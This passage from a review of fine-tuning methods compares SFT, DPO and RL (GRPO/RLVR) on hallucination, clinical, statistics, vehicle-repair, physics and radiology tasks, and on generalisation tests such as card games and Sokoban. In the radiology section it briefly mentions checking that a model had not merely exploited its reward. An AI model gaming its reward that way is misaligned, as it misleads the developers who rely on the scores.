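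The weight $\alpha$ has to exceed 1. With the Brier part alone, a model that is right 20 per cent of the time and gives a confidence of 0.2 scores 0.84 on average, but it could score 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With $\alpha$ = 2, trying to answer scores 1.24 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer still scores 1.

On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of questions answered from 47 to about 80 per cent, and accuracy from 43 to 69 per cent. The team used a small added component to read confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether confidence stated in words would work as well. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models tend to use a narrow range of high figures when stating confidence, so reinforcement learning rarely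 samples a low one to reward. Adding an SFT stage before reinforcement learning to teach a wider range, with targets based on the model's own success rate, improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

### Reward or algorithm

Chen, Asai and colleagues used VeriScore to choose the answers for SFT and DPO and as the reward in one GRPO run, so their results can be used to compare the three algorithms. On the 8B model's long answers, the error rate fell by 1.0 point with SFT, 8.5 with DPO and 21.3 with GRPO. The choice of algorithm matters, although GRPO also benefited from about 128,000 new answers scored during training.

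Experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that these new answers are an important part of the difference. They used DPO to train the model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer on questions it never got right, and a correct answer to a wrong one on the rest. Across the four question sets, 51.1 per cent of answers were still wrong, down from 54.1 per cent before training. Repeating DPO with new pairs from the latest model lowered this to 31.7 per cent after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 42.8 per cent. With GRPO and the three-way reward, 18.8 per cent of answers were wrong.

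The two methods in that comparison also define a good answer differently. Abstention was the preferred response in the DPO pairs only if none of 256 samples was correct, so a question the model got right 2 per cent of the time counted as one it should answer. Under the three-way reward, abstention is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 50 per cent. Some of GRPO's advantage must come from this stricter standard.

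Changing the reward while keeping the algorithm has larger effects, and can reverse the result. With GRPO, using the quality rating as the reward raised the 8B model's error rate on long answers by 3.5 points, whereas using Binary RAR lowered it by 24.4 points. With DPO, correcting the labels turned an increase in Qwen2-7B's hallucinations into a small decrease. The reward therefore determines whether a model learns to guess or to abstain, and training on fresh answers reinforces whichever behaviour it favours. A law firm that moves from DPO to reinforcement learning but still gives "I don't know" the same score as an invented case should expect the model to confidently invent cases more often.

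## Wrong judgements in medicine and other specialist work

A model makes a wrong judgement if it recommends metformin despite having the information that the patient's kidney failure rules the drug out. The model has to draw the right conclusion from that information, because more facts would not correct the error and abstaining would leave the doctor without an answer. Researchers have tried SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on such errors in several fields, and the most direct comparison of SFT and DPO comes from medicine.

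### SFT and DPO on clinical tasks

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, trained two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on four kinds of task. For each task they ran SFT first, picked the version that did best on a separate development set, and started DPO from that version. Both stages used the same prompts and preferred answers, and DPO added a rejected answer for each prompt. Every task had fewer than 5,000 training examples, because a single hospital could hardly collect many more.

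- Simple classification. The model decides whether a passage describes a urinary tract infection, which requires both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. GPT-4 wrote the cases and three physicians corrected them. The training set had 300 cases, and the rejected answer was the wrong diagnosis.
- Clinical reasoning. The model answers open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment, adapted from US medical licensing exams. There were 4,095 questions for training and 410 for testing. The rejected answer was a wrong option picked at random from the original multiple-choice question. At least two physicians graded each of the model's answers.
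- Triage. The model reads a patient's message and decides whether it is urgent, and whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. One physician labelled real messages from Stanford clinics, 1,300 of them for training. The rejected answer was the label that the physician had not chosen.
- Summarisation. The model condenses a hospital discharge note into two or three sentences. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and the older Llama 2 7B wrote the rejected ones, with 4,500 notes for training. GPT-4 also graded the results from 1 to 5.

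The table gives F1 scores for classification and triage. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Llama 3: before / SFT / DPO | Mistral: before / SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection (F1) | 0.63 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Clinical reasoning (accuracy) | 7% / 28% / 36% | 22% / 33% / 40% |
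| Triage, who should reply (F1) | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.58 or 0.52 / 0.66 |
| Triage, urgency (F1) | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.87 / 0.85 |
| Summaries (1 to 5) | 4.11 / 4.21 / 4.34 | 3.93 / 3.98 / 4.08 |

DPO was significantly better than SFT alone in seven of these ten comparisons. The exceptions were urinary infection in both models and urgency in Mistral, where neither kind of training helped. The improvement on summaries was reliable but small.

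In clinical reasoning, DPO raised Llama 3 from about 115 correct answers to about 148 out of 410, a useful gain, but the model still got nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong. Its score before SFT, 7 per cent, is suspiciously low for a model of this size, so some of SFT's gain may come from learning to name a single diagnosis in the expected form, as happened when Ma and Hewitt graded trivia answers by exact match.

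After SFT, Mistral's score for choosing who should reply is 0.52 in the article's abstract but 0.58 in its body. DPO therefore improves on SFT by either 0.14 or 0.08. The body also gives a P value above 0.99 for the change from 0.49, which seems to fit 0.52 better.

DPO took two to four times as much computing time as SFT. For example, 1,000 training steps on summaries took about 50 minutes with SFT and 160 minutes with DPO. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports a similar ratio, with an estimated 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 for DPO on one graphics processor. DPO takes longer because it processes two answers per example instead of one, and its loss compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. For datasets this small, the extra computing time is minor compared with a physician's time.

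### Whether rejected answers explain the gain

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word association, while DPO leads to deeper comprehension because it trains the model on wrong answers as well as right ones.

That can't fully explain the triage results. Each decision has only two possible answers, so the label "urgent" already implies that "non-urgent" is wrong, and SFT also lowers the probability of the wrong label. The rejected answer gives DPO no information that SFT lacked, yet Llama 3 improved from 0.58 to 0.74 at deciding who should reply. The improvement must come from how DPO uses the labels or from how much training the model received.

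The amount of training could well matter, because the DPO models had all the training of the SFT models plus another stage, and no model received the same amount of extra SFT. Savage and colleagues set the number of SFT steps by finding where the error on held-out examples levelled off, but accuracy can keep rising after that point. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) saw signs of overtraining about 100 steps into an SFT run on physics problems, yet accuracy on new problems rose from 44.6 to 58.4 per cent over the rest of the run. Their examples were long solutions, and training on short clinical labels may work differently, but a longer SFT run would have been an obvious control for the clinical study.

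*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* is a closer comparison because it also tried SFT on preference pairs and found it consistently less effective than DPO. However, it measured only how well the models ranked answers, and DPO trains ranking directly.

A model can get better at ranking answers without giving more accurate ones. *MedLLM* (2026) applied DPO to a medical model with only about 0.1 billion parameters. The gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers widened sharply, but accuracy changed little. The paper concludes that, at this size, DPO refines distinctions the model can already make. This is compatible with Savage and colleagues' results, because their models were far larger. Still, a wider gap is poor evidence of better understanding.

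Savage and colleagues' choice of rejected answers may also have limited DPO's benefit. For clinical reasoning, they used random wrong options, which were not necessarily the mistakes the model was making. Suppose a model tends to diagnose pneumonia when the patient has a clot in the lung. Training it on a pair with asthma as the rejected answer does little to correct that error, just as rejecting 500 mg in the dosing example did nothing to make 150 mg less likely. Sampling the model's own wrong answers would probably make better pairs.

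GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and also graded the results, so the DPO models may have scored higher partly because their summaries had become more like GPT-4's.

The study had no reinforcement learning arm and did not test whether the models lost abilities outside the trained task. It supports adding DPO after SFT on some clinical tasks, but it does not show that DPO would do better than SFT given the same computing time.

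### Clear rules and judgement

Savage and colleagues conclude that SFT is sufficient for tasks with a well-defined rule, and that DPO is better for tasks that require judgement. The urinary infection task is the only rule-based task in the journal article. After SFT, the models scored 0.98 and 0.97 on it, so DPO had almost no errors left to correct. DPO's failure to improve on SFT is therefore weak evidence about whether DPO can teach rules.

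An earlier version of the paper, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), includes a second rule-based task, on which the models had plenty of room to improve. The models had to say why a patient's blood sodium was low. The 1,200 cases differed only in three laboratory values, and the answer was one of three equally common causes: loss of fluid, drinking too much water, or a hormone disorder that makes the body retain water.

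Neither SFT nor DPO worked, and the models apparently learned almost nothing from 700 training examples. Both models started with an F1 of 0.18. After SFT, Llama 3 stayed at 0.18 and Mistral fell to 0.16. After DPO, Llama 3 reached 0.27, which was not a significant improvement, and Mistral stayed at 0.16. If these scores are averages over the three causes, a model that gave the same diagnosis every time would score about 0.17.

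This result suggests that dividing tasks into rules and judgement is too simple. A doctor would find both rules easy to state, but one depends on recognising symptoms described in words and the other on comparing numbers. The training answers for the sodium task contained only the diagnosis, so the models had to work out the comparisons. Examples with each comparison written out might have taught them more. A hospital with fixed cut-offs could also put them in a short program and use the language model to find the laboratory values in the notes.

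SFT seems well suited to rules about the form of an answer. *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) fine-tuned a model to turn Arabic requests into commands for software tools, and counted its types of failure before and after.

| Type of failure | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Command that the software cannot read | 80.7% | 0.76% |
| Tool that does not exist | 0.04% | 24.7% |
| Wrong choice of tool | 3.3% | 23.6% |
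| Wrong details passed to the tool | 5.4% | 20.2% |

Before training, the model rarely produced a readable command, so the test rarely showed whether it would have picked the right tool. SFT almost eliminated these errors of form, which made the model's errors of judgement visible. The increase in wrong choices therefore doesn't show that SFT made the model's judgement worse, although a developer who looked only at the new distribution of errors might think so.

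### Statistics and vehicle repair

Two studies of small models tested preference optimisation in other fields, with much less effect on the target task than in the clinical study.

In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) wanted a 3-billion-parameter model to answer statistics questions without losing its general abilities. They tried several mixtures of SFT data and followed some with GRPO or DPO. They tested the resulting models on 287 multiple-choice statistics questions, school mathematics problems, and school science questions.

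| Training | Statistics | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.2 3B Instruct) | 37.6% | 64.4% | 43.6% |
| SFT version 2 | 39.7% | 58.5% | 40.4% |
| SFT version 2, then GRPO (three settings) | 40.1–40.4% | 54.0–57.2% | 35.3–39.9% |
| SFT version 2, then DPO | 40.1% | 57.9% | 40.3% |
| SFT version 3.4 | 41.1% | 54.6% | 40.6% |
| SFT version 3.4, then DPO | 41.5% | 59.0% | 41.8% |

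Zeng and Huang conclude that GRPO was unstable and often harmed general abilities, whereas DPO restored some of what SFT had damaged. On version 3.3 of the SFT model, DPO raised the mathematics score from 53.6 to 57.2 per cent and the science score from 36.8 to 41.1 per cent.

GRPO and DPO barely improved scores on statistics itself. One question is worth 0.35 points, so GRPO corrected one or two more answers than SFT version 2, and DPO corrected at most one on any version. The best SFT model answered only 11 more questions correctly than the starting model.

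The comparison between GRPO and DPO is also limited, because only version 2 received both. On that version, DPO lowered the mathematics score by 0.7 points and GRPO lowered it by between 1.4 and 4.6. The recoveries that favour DPO came from versions on which Zeng and Huang did not try GRPO. On another version, GRPO slightly raised all three scores.

The training data differed too. About half of the DPO pairs concerned mathematics, which might explain why mathematics scores recovered. But GRPO's data also included school mathematics problems, and its scores on them still fell. Zeng and Huang don't say in their main text what reward GRPO used, so the result isn't clear evidence for or against either RLHF or RLVR.

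DPO's benefit also depended on the starting model. When Zeng and Huang began with the base version of Llama, which had no instruction training, DPO after SFT lowered the mathematics score from 33.9 to 27.9 per cent. When they added general instruction training before SFT, DPO still lowered the score, from 36.5 to 27.0 per cent. They suspect that a model needs to follow instructions well before it can learn from preferences.

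Kumar, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, trained another 3-billion-parameter model, DiagnosticSLM, to diagnose vehicle faults. It went through continued pre-training on automotive text, SFT on a mixture of automotive and general examples, and then DPO. On 876 multiple-choice questions modelled on mechanics' certification exams, it scored 44.4 per cent after SFT and 45.3 per cent after DPO.

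That difference is eight questions and could easily be due to chance. DPO took 144 GPU-hours, while SFT took 47. Domain data in the earlier stages mattered much more. The model scored 38.2 per cent with the same SFT data but no continued pre-training, and 37.8 per cent with continued pre-training but only general SFT data.

DPO probably had a small effect because few of its preference pairs can have included a faulty car diagnosis. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of prompts and replies. Kumar and colleagues plan to repeat the DPO stage with automotive pairs.

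| Test | What the DPO pairs showed | After SFT | After DPO | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning, Llama 3 | Right and wrong answers to exam questions | 28% | 36% | About 33 of 410 |
| Clinical reasoning, Mistral | Right and wrong answers to exam questions | 33% | 40% | About 29 of 410 |
| Statistics, SFT version 3.4 | Better and worse answers in statistics and mathematics | 41.1% | 41.5% | 1 of 287 |
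| Vehicle repair | Better and worse replies to general requests | 44.4% | 45.3% | 8 of 876 |

Pairs do not always have to come from the field being corrected. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, DPO on general pairs with no legal content made two models better at ranking legal answers. Those pairs contrasted replies that kept to the supplied documents with replies that did not, and the legal test measured much the same fault. It seems more important for pairs to show the error the developer wants to remove than to share its subject. The statistics result suggests that even relevant pairs may not be enough.

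### Which errors disappeared in physics

A higher score doesn't show whether a model reasons better or makes fewer memory errors. To find out, Woodward and colleagues classified a model's errors before and after training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on problems in quantum field theory, using SFT or GRPO. The model wrote its final answer as a short program, and a checker compared the program's output with the correct values. The GRPO runs were a form of RLVR, with a reward of 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. The SFT runs used correct solutions to the same training problems, written by a larger model.

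On new problems of the same type, accuracy rose from 39.4 to 58.4 per cent with SFT and to 54.1 per cent with reinforcement learning. Woodward and colleagues tried three larger models as teachers to write the SFT solutions, and the scores ranged from 47.3 to 58.4 per cent. SFT scored higher than reinforcement learning only with the best teacher. That teacher was the weakest of the three at physics, but it may have worked best because its style of reasoning was closest to the student's.

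Woodward and colleagues then had another language model sort the errors into four types:

- Factual: the model recalls a wrong fact, misreads the question or contradicts its own earlier result. In one solution it stated that the square of a certain matrix was minus the identity, when it is plus the identity.
- Mathematical: it makes a mistake in algebra or calculus, such as expanding (2*x* − 1)² as *x*² − 2*x* + 1.
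- Logical: it draws a conclusion that does not follow. In one case it derived that a quantity grew as *z*² and then concluded that it shrank as *z*⁻².
- Executional: it reasons correctly but writes the wrong program, for example by entering 1/3 after deriving 1/4.

The analysis covered the 20 problems that each method improved most. Ten problems were on both lists, which allows a direct comparison. The last two rows show the published rates multiplied by the number of wrong attempts.

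| Ten shared problems | Before | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attempts | 721 | 240 | 214 |
| Major factual errors per wrong attempt | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Major mathematical errors per wrong attempt | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Factual errors in total (approximate) | 400 | 70 | 70 |
| Mathematical errors in total (approximate) | 360 | 150 | 130 |

RLVR and SFT each removed about five-sixths of the factual errors and three-fifths of the mathematical ones. Mathematical errors per wrong attempt still rose, because wrong attempts fell by a larger proportion (67 per cent with RLVR and 70 per cent with SFT).

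Logical errors (faulty inferences) are the most relevant to wrong judgements. On the 20 problems that SFT improved most, their rate hardly changed, from 0.28 to 0.30 per wrong attempt. They became rarer overall because the model made far fewer wrong attempts, and the pattern was similar for reinforcement learning. Neither method reduced logical errors more than other kinds of error.

Woodward and colleagues note that people usually expect SFT to teach knowledge and reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Here reinforcement learning reduced factual errors about as much as SFT did, although the model never saw a worked solution. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that rewards can improve recall of stored facts. But the factual category also includes misreadings and self-contradictions, so more careful reading could explain some of the reduction.

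These counts describe problems picked because the training had worked on them, so the reductions would be smaller across the whole test. The methods also helped with partly different problems. Over all 80 problems, the correlation between the two methods' changes in accuracy was 0.43.

### Further training after SFT in radiology and law

Researchers in radiology have made several comparisons by adding another training stage to the same SFT model. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) applied four versions of preference optimisation to a model that writes chest X-ray reports. All four outperformed SFT alone on two datasets.

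Reinforcement learning has given similar results when researchers reward the clinical content of a report. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), GRPO after SFT improved chest X-ray reports even on GREEN, a quality measure not included in the reward, which makes it less likely that the model had merely exploited the reward. GRPO after SFT also improved *Astra* (2026), a model that writes reports on three-dimensional CT scans, mostly in difficult cases and on rarer errors that SFT had not corrected.

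SFT with better examples can sometimes achieve as much as reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026) started with models fine-tuned to read a radiology report and name the disease. GRPO improved their classifications and reasoning without any written examples of reasoning. A second round of SFT on a small number of such examples improved the reasoning more than GRPO did. A hospital whose radiologists have time to write out their reasoning might therefore get more from SFT, while one with only the final diagnoses could use GRPO.

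In law, *LegalDrill* (2026) found that small models reasoned more accurately after DPO than after SFT alone in every setting tested. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) found that GRPO led to substantially more accurate citations of Thai law than SFT. The reward came either from a cheap measure of similarity in meaning or from a large judge model, which cost more than 2.5 times as much to run. The cheap measure worked well on questions like those in training, but on harder tax questions it no longer tracked answer quality.

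Adding a stage of DPO or GRPO to an SFT model has improved specialist answers in medicine, radiology and law, but the benefit can be close to zero, as in the statistics and vehicle repair studies. In most of these studies the improved model had more training than the SFT model, so extra SFT might have produced part of the same gain.

Other conclusions have much less support. Only Zeng and Huang found that GRPO is less stable than DPO, and the gains from GRPO in radiology and Thai law suggest their result may reflect their reward or settings. The division between tasks that need only SFT and tasks that need DPO comes from Savage and colleagues, and their own sodium task does not fit it. A hospital that wants better triage could test its physicians' labels more fairly by training one copy of the SFT model with DPO and another with further SFT for the same number of GPU-hours.

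## Whether a correction holds on new cases

A hospital that has corrected its model's advice on metformin also wants good advice when a doctor phrases the question differently or the case is harder. Whether the correction carries over to such cases depends heavily on the data used for SFT, according to papers published since *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). That title is the source of the slogan for a common view that SFT memorises its training examples, while reinforcement learning teaches something that applies to new cases.

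### Cards and street directions

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks. The first was the card game described earlier, in which the jack, queen and king have different values in training and in the test. The second was a navigation task in which the model followed written directions through real streets, using compass words such as "north" in training and words such as "left" in the test. Two further tests used the same rules but different images: the model trained on black suits and was tested on red ones, or trained on routes in New York and was tested on routes in other cities.

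The team first trained the model with a round of SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute for each. The reinforcement learning was RLVR, since a program checked the answers. The program also returned feedback on what was wrong with each attempt, and the model could then try again.

| What changed in the test | Before | After RLVR | After more SFT |
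|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards in images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words, streets in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, streets in images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RLVR improved every score and SFT lowered every score, but the size of the effect varied widely. Under the new card values, the RLVR model still failed in 85 per cent of games.

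The drop from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent is also too large to be explained by a loss of navigation skill alone. That test scored single steps, and a model picking at random from the permitted directions would score well above 1.3 per cent. The SFT model was probably still answering in compass words.

Part of RLVR's advantage came from the retries. RLVR raised the model's score under the new values by 0.48 points with one attempt at each card problem and by 5.99 points with ten. A hospital's model seldom has a program that points out its mistakes before the doctor reads the answer, so the single-attempt figure may be closer to what a hospital would see.

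Reinforcement learning also depended on the first round of SFT. Without it, every run on the card game failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the program could not extract an answer. But after too much SFT on the old card values, the model never recovered under the new ones, even with reinforcement learning.

### From mathematics to other abilities

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether training a model in mathematics improves it in other subjects. Among more than 20 published reasoning models, those trained with reinforcement learning carried their gains over to other tasks more consistently than those trained with SFT. The models differed in many other ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment.

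They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. For SFT, they used only the correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers, which is again RLVR.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
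| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Healthcare exams (HEAD-QA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

SFT carried over to science and planning about as well as RLVR did. The two methods differed most on programming and on everyday tasks that need little reasoning, where SFT mainly damaged abilities the model already had.

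This comparison has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' experiments, because the SFT answers came from another model and the RLVR answers came from the model being trained. The training was also short, which turned out to matter.

### Fixed prompts and bare answers

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reused the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then tested the models both with these commands and with new names given in the prompt, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. As in the earlier study, models trained with SFT did well with the original commands and failed completely with the new ones.

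To find out why, the team built a "fake" test in which they told the model to answer with numbers, but the program accepted only the old words. The fine-tuned Qwen model solved 93 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 98 per cent in the ordinary test. It could still solve the puzzles but no longer followed the instructions about how to answer.

Lin and colleagues think this happened because every training prompt contained the same instructions, so the right answer depended only on the position of the boxes and the model could ignore everything else. They therefore replaced the four commands with random words in each training example and stated in the prompt what those words meant. For the cards, they varied the values of the jack, queen and king. They also tried training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers.

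| Training | Sokoban: old commands | Sokoban: numbered commands | Sokoban: larger grid, two boxes | Cards: old values | Cards: 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 71% | 0% |
| SFT, bare answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 82% | 6% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 96% | 86% |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 97% | 89% |
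| RLVR after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 92% | 76% |

The Sokoban figures are for Qwen2.5-7B and the card figures for Llama-3.1-8B.

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed commands, but they did little for Chu and colleagues' own card test, in which the face cards take values of 11, 12 and 13. They raised the score on that test only from 0 to 6 per cent, whereas worked reasoning raised it to 86 per cent even with fixed prompts. The new card values require a new calculation, which a model trained on bare answers has never practised writing out, whereas renamed commands require attention to the instructions.

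Combining both changes beat RLVR in nearly every test, but with Llama on the five-card game, RLVR scored 37 per cent against 23. The comparison has three weaknesses. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the team had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so SFT was transferring what the Qwen model had learned through RLVR. The team also chose the best version of each model by its average score on the tests themselves. Their RLVR run with Llama on Sokoban reached only 43 per cent even with the old commands, which makes it a weak baseline.

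### Longer training, better examples and larger models

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on worked reasoning from Qwen3-32B for about 20,000 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, their results were much like those of Huan and colleagues, with a large gain in mathematics and little or no gain elsewhere. As training continued to eight passes, scores on programming, science and instruction-following fell at first, then rose above where they had started.

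The model's replies grew much longer as scores fell, then shortened as scores recovered. Early in training, the model imitated the look of long reasoning and pursued unproductive approaches. Later it checked its work more and reached correct answers sooner. If replies are still unusually long, a poor score on new cases may mean that training stopped too early.

This advice conflicts with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that stopping training early protected the model's existing factual knowledge. The results probably differ because the training examples did. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the damage came mostly from training on facts the model did not know, while Ren and colleagues trained on methods of solving problems. A hospital whose worked examples also contain unfamiliar facts could face both effects.

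Ren and colleagues also changed the examples while keeping the model and training schedule the same. The scores below are for the 14-billion-parameter model after eight passes.

| Training examples | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
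| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The human solutions often skipped steps, and training on them lowered every score in the table. A developer who tried only that dataset would have concluded that SFT does not generalise.

In both the arithmetic game and the card experiment, the model combines a few numbers to reach a target. SFT on the card game didn't carry over even to new card values, but SFT on the arithmetic game improved performance in programming and science. The training examples for the arithmetic game included trial and error, backtracking and checking, which are useful in other subjects.

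Smaller models gained less from the same examples. On each test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved only marginally or got worse, and its replies stayed long. SFT beat GRPO on all five reasoning tests when both were used to train the 14-billion-parameter model on the same problems for the same number of updates. Ren and colleagues don't conclude that SFT is generally better, because the two runs used different amounts of compute and GRPO is sensitive to its reward and settings. The long reasoning also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests.

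### Matching the number of answers

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on far more answers than SFT does. Hou, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026). They again used RLVR, training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems with eight answers per problem. They then trained SFT models on datasets that matched this run more and more closely, and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests outside mathematics.

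The researchers first trained the SFT model on one correct answer per problem. They then used as many correct answers to each problem as the RLVR run had produced, 39,623 in all, and the SFT model came close to the RLVR model. Finally, they added 98,641 wrong answers to match the RLVR run's total number of answers. Wrong solutions can help because many of their intermediate steps are correct, but most hospitals would probably not want to train a model on wrong doses.

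| Training | Number of examples | Average outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RLVR | – | 43.8 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, answers from the RLVR model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, answers from the RLVR model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% from the RLVR model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | 44.4 |

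SFT matched RLVR when trained on enough of the right answers. The best SFT mixture led by 0.6 points, but this lead doesn't show that SFT is better, because it is about the size of the sampling error in the difference and the team trained each model only once. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RLVR scored 42.5.

The source of the answers mattered as much as their number. Nine times as many answers from Qwen3-14B raised the average by only 1.8 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best mixture took 90 per cent of its answers from the RLVR model, and for Qwen3-8B-Base it took half. A developer therefore has to run reinforcement learning first to get this dataset, so the experiment is more useful for explaining the gap than for saving money. Ordinary SFT on similar answers can reproduce RLVR's advantage, which suggests that much of that advantage comes from the answers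 RLVR trains on.

Part of RLVR's average gain may also come from writing answers in a form that can be scored, rather than from better reasoning. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so guessing should score at least 10 per cent. The untrained model scored 9.2, the RLVR model 45.7, and the SFT model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem 1.1. The scores below chance suggest that scoring often failed to extract an answer from the model's reply. This test and two others account for about four-fifths of RLVR's average gain.

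Hou and colleagues also investigated why more solutions per problem help. They used a language model to sort the solutions into 138 methods, such as symmetry and modular arithmetic. A few methods were very common and many were rare, so datasets with more solutions per problem covered more of the rare ones. The team then trained a model without the solutions that used rare methods. On MMLU-Pro, it used rare methods in 40 correct answers, compared with 108 for a model trained on the full range of methods.

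Hou and colleagues found that, with compute held constant, repeating fewer distinct solutions gave lower scores outside mathematics. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, found that eight passes through 2,500 examples beat one pass through 20,000. The results are compatible, because Hou and colleagues' larger datasets also repeated each problem several times, with a different solution each time. Together they suggest that a model benefits from training on the same problem repeatedly and on more than one solution to it.

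Filtering the training data can help too. Hou and colleagues got better results outside mathematics after dropping the problems that the RLVR run had never solved. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that filtering the SFT data narrows the gap between SFT and RL in models that read images.

### Which strategies each method strengthens

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a theory in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that accounts for much of this. In their theory, a model answers by first picking a strategy and then carrying it out. SFT strengthens the strategies in the examples, while reinforcement learning strengthens any strategy that earns the reward, including those that no teacher would have shown.

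Let $M$ be the set of strategies that work on a new question, and let $S$ be the strategies that worked most widely on the training questions, with more weight on questions that resemble the new one. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training, then after reinforcement learning with a vanishingly small KL penalty, the probability of choosing a strategy that works is

$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

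Reinforcement learning removes every strategy outside $S$ and keeps those in $S$ in their original proportions. SFT keeps the strategies that the teacher demonstrated most often on similar questions.

Suppose a model works out children's doses by giving the adult amount 60 per cent of the time, multiplying by weight 20 per cent of the time, using an age table 15 per cent of the time, and scaling by body surface area 5 per cent of the time. Only the last three methods give an acceptable dose on every training question. After reinforcement learning, the model uses those three methods 50, 37.5 and 12.5 per cent of the time, respectively. After SFT on examples that always multiply by weight, it uses that method every time.

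If a nurse asks about a child whose weight and height are unrecorded, only the age table works. The model trained with reinforcement learning uses it 37.5 per cent of the time, and the SFT model never does. Both models fail on an adult who needs the adult amount, because both kinds of training removed the strategy that works for that patient. The theory therefore predicts that a model can also lose abilities through reinforcement learning.

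The proofs assume a much simplified model in which, among other things, training questions don't interfere with one another. Real training also stops long before any strategy reaches zero. But the experiments show a similar pattern. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics, using either RLVR or SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B.

| Test | Qwen: before / SFT / RLVR | Gemma: before / SFT / RLVR |
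|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA) | 42.4 / 56.1 / 47.3 | 38.1 / 32.8 / 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 / 61.8 / 66.1 | 69.3 / 49.6 / 65.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 / 18.8 / 35.3 | 30.5 / 8.9 / 30.8 |
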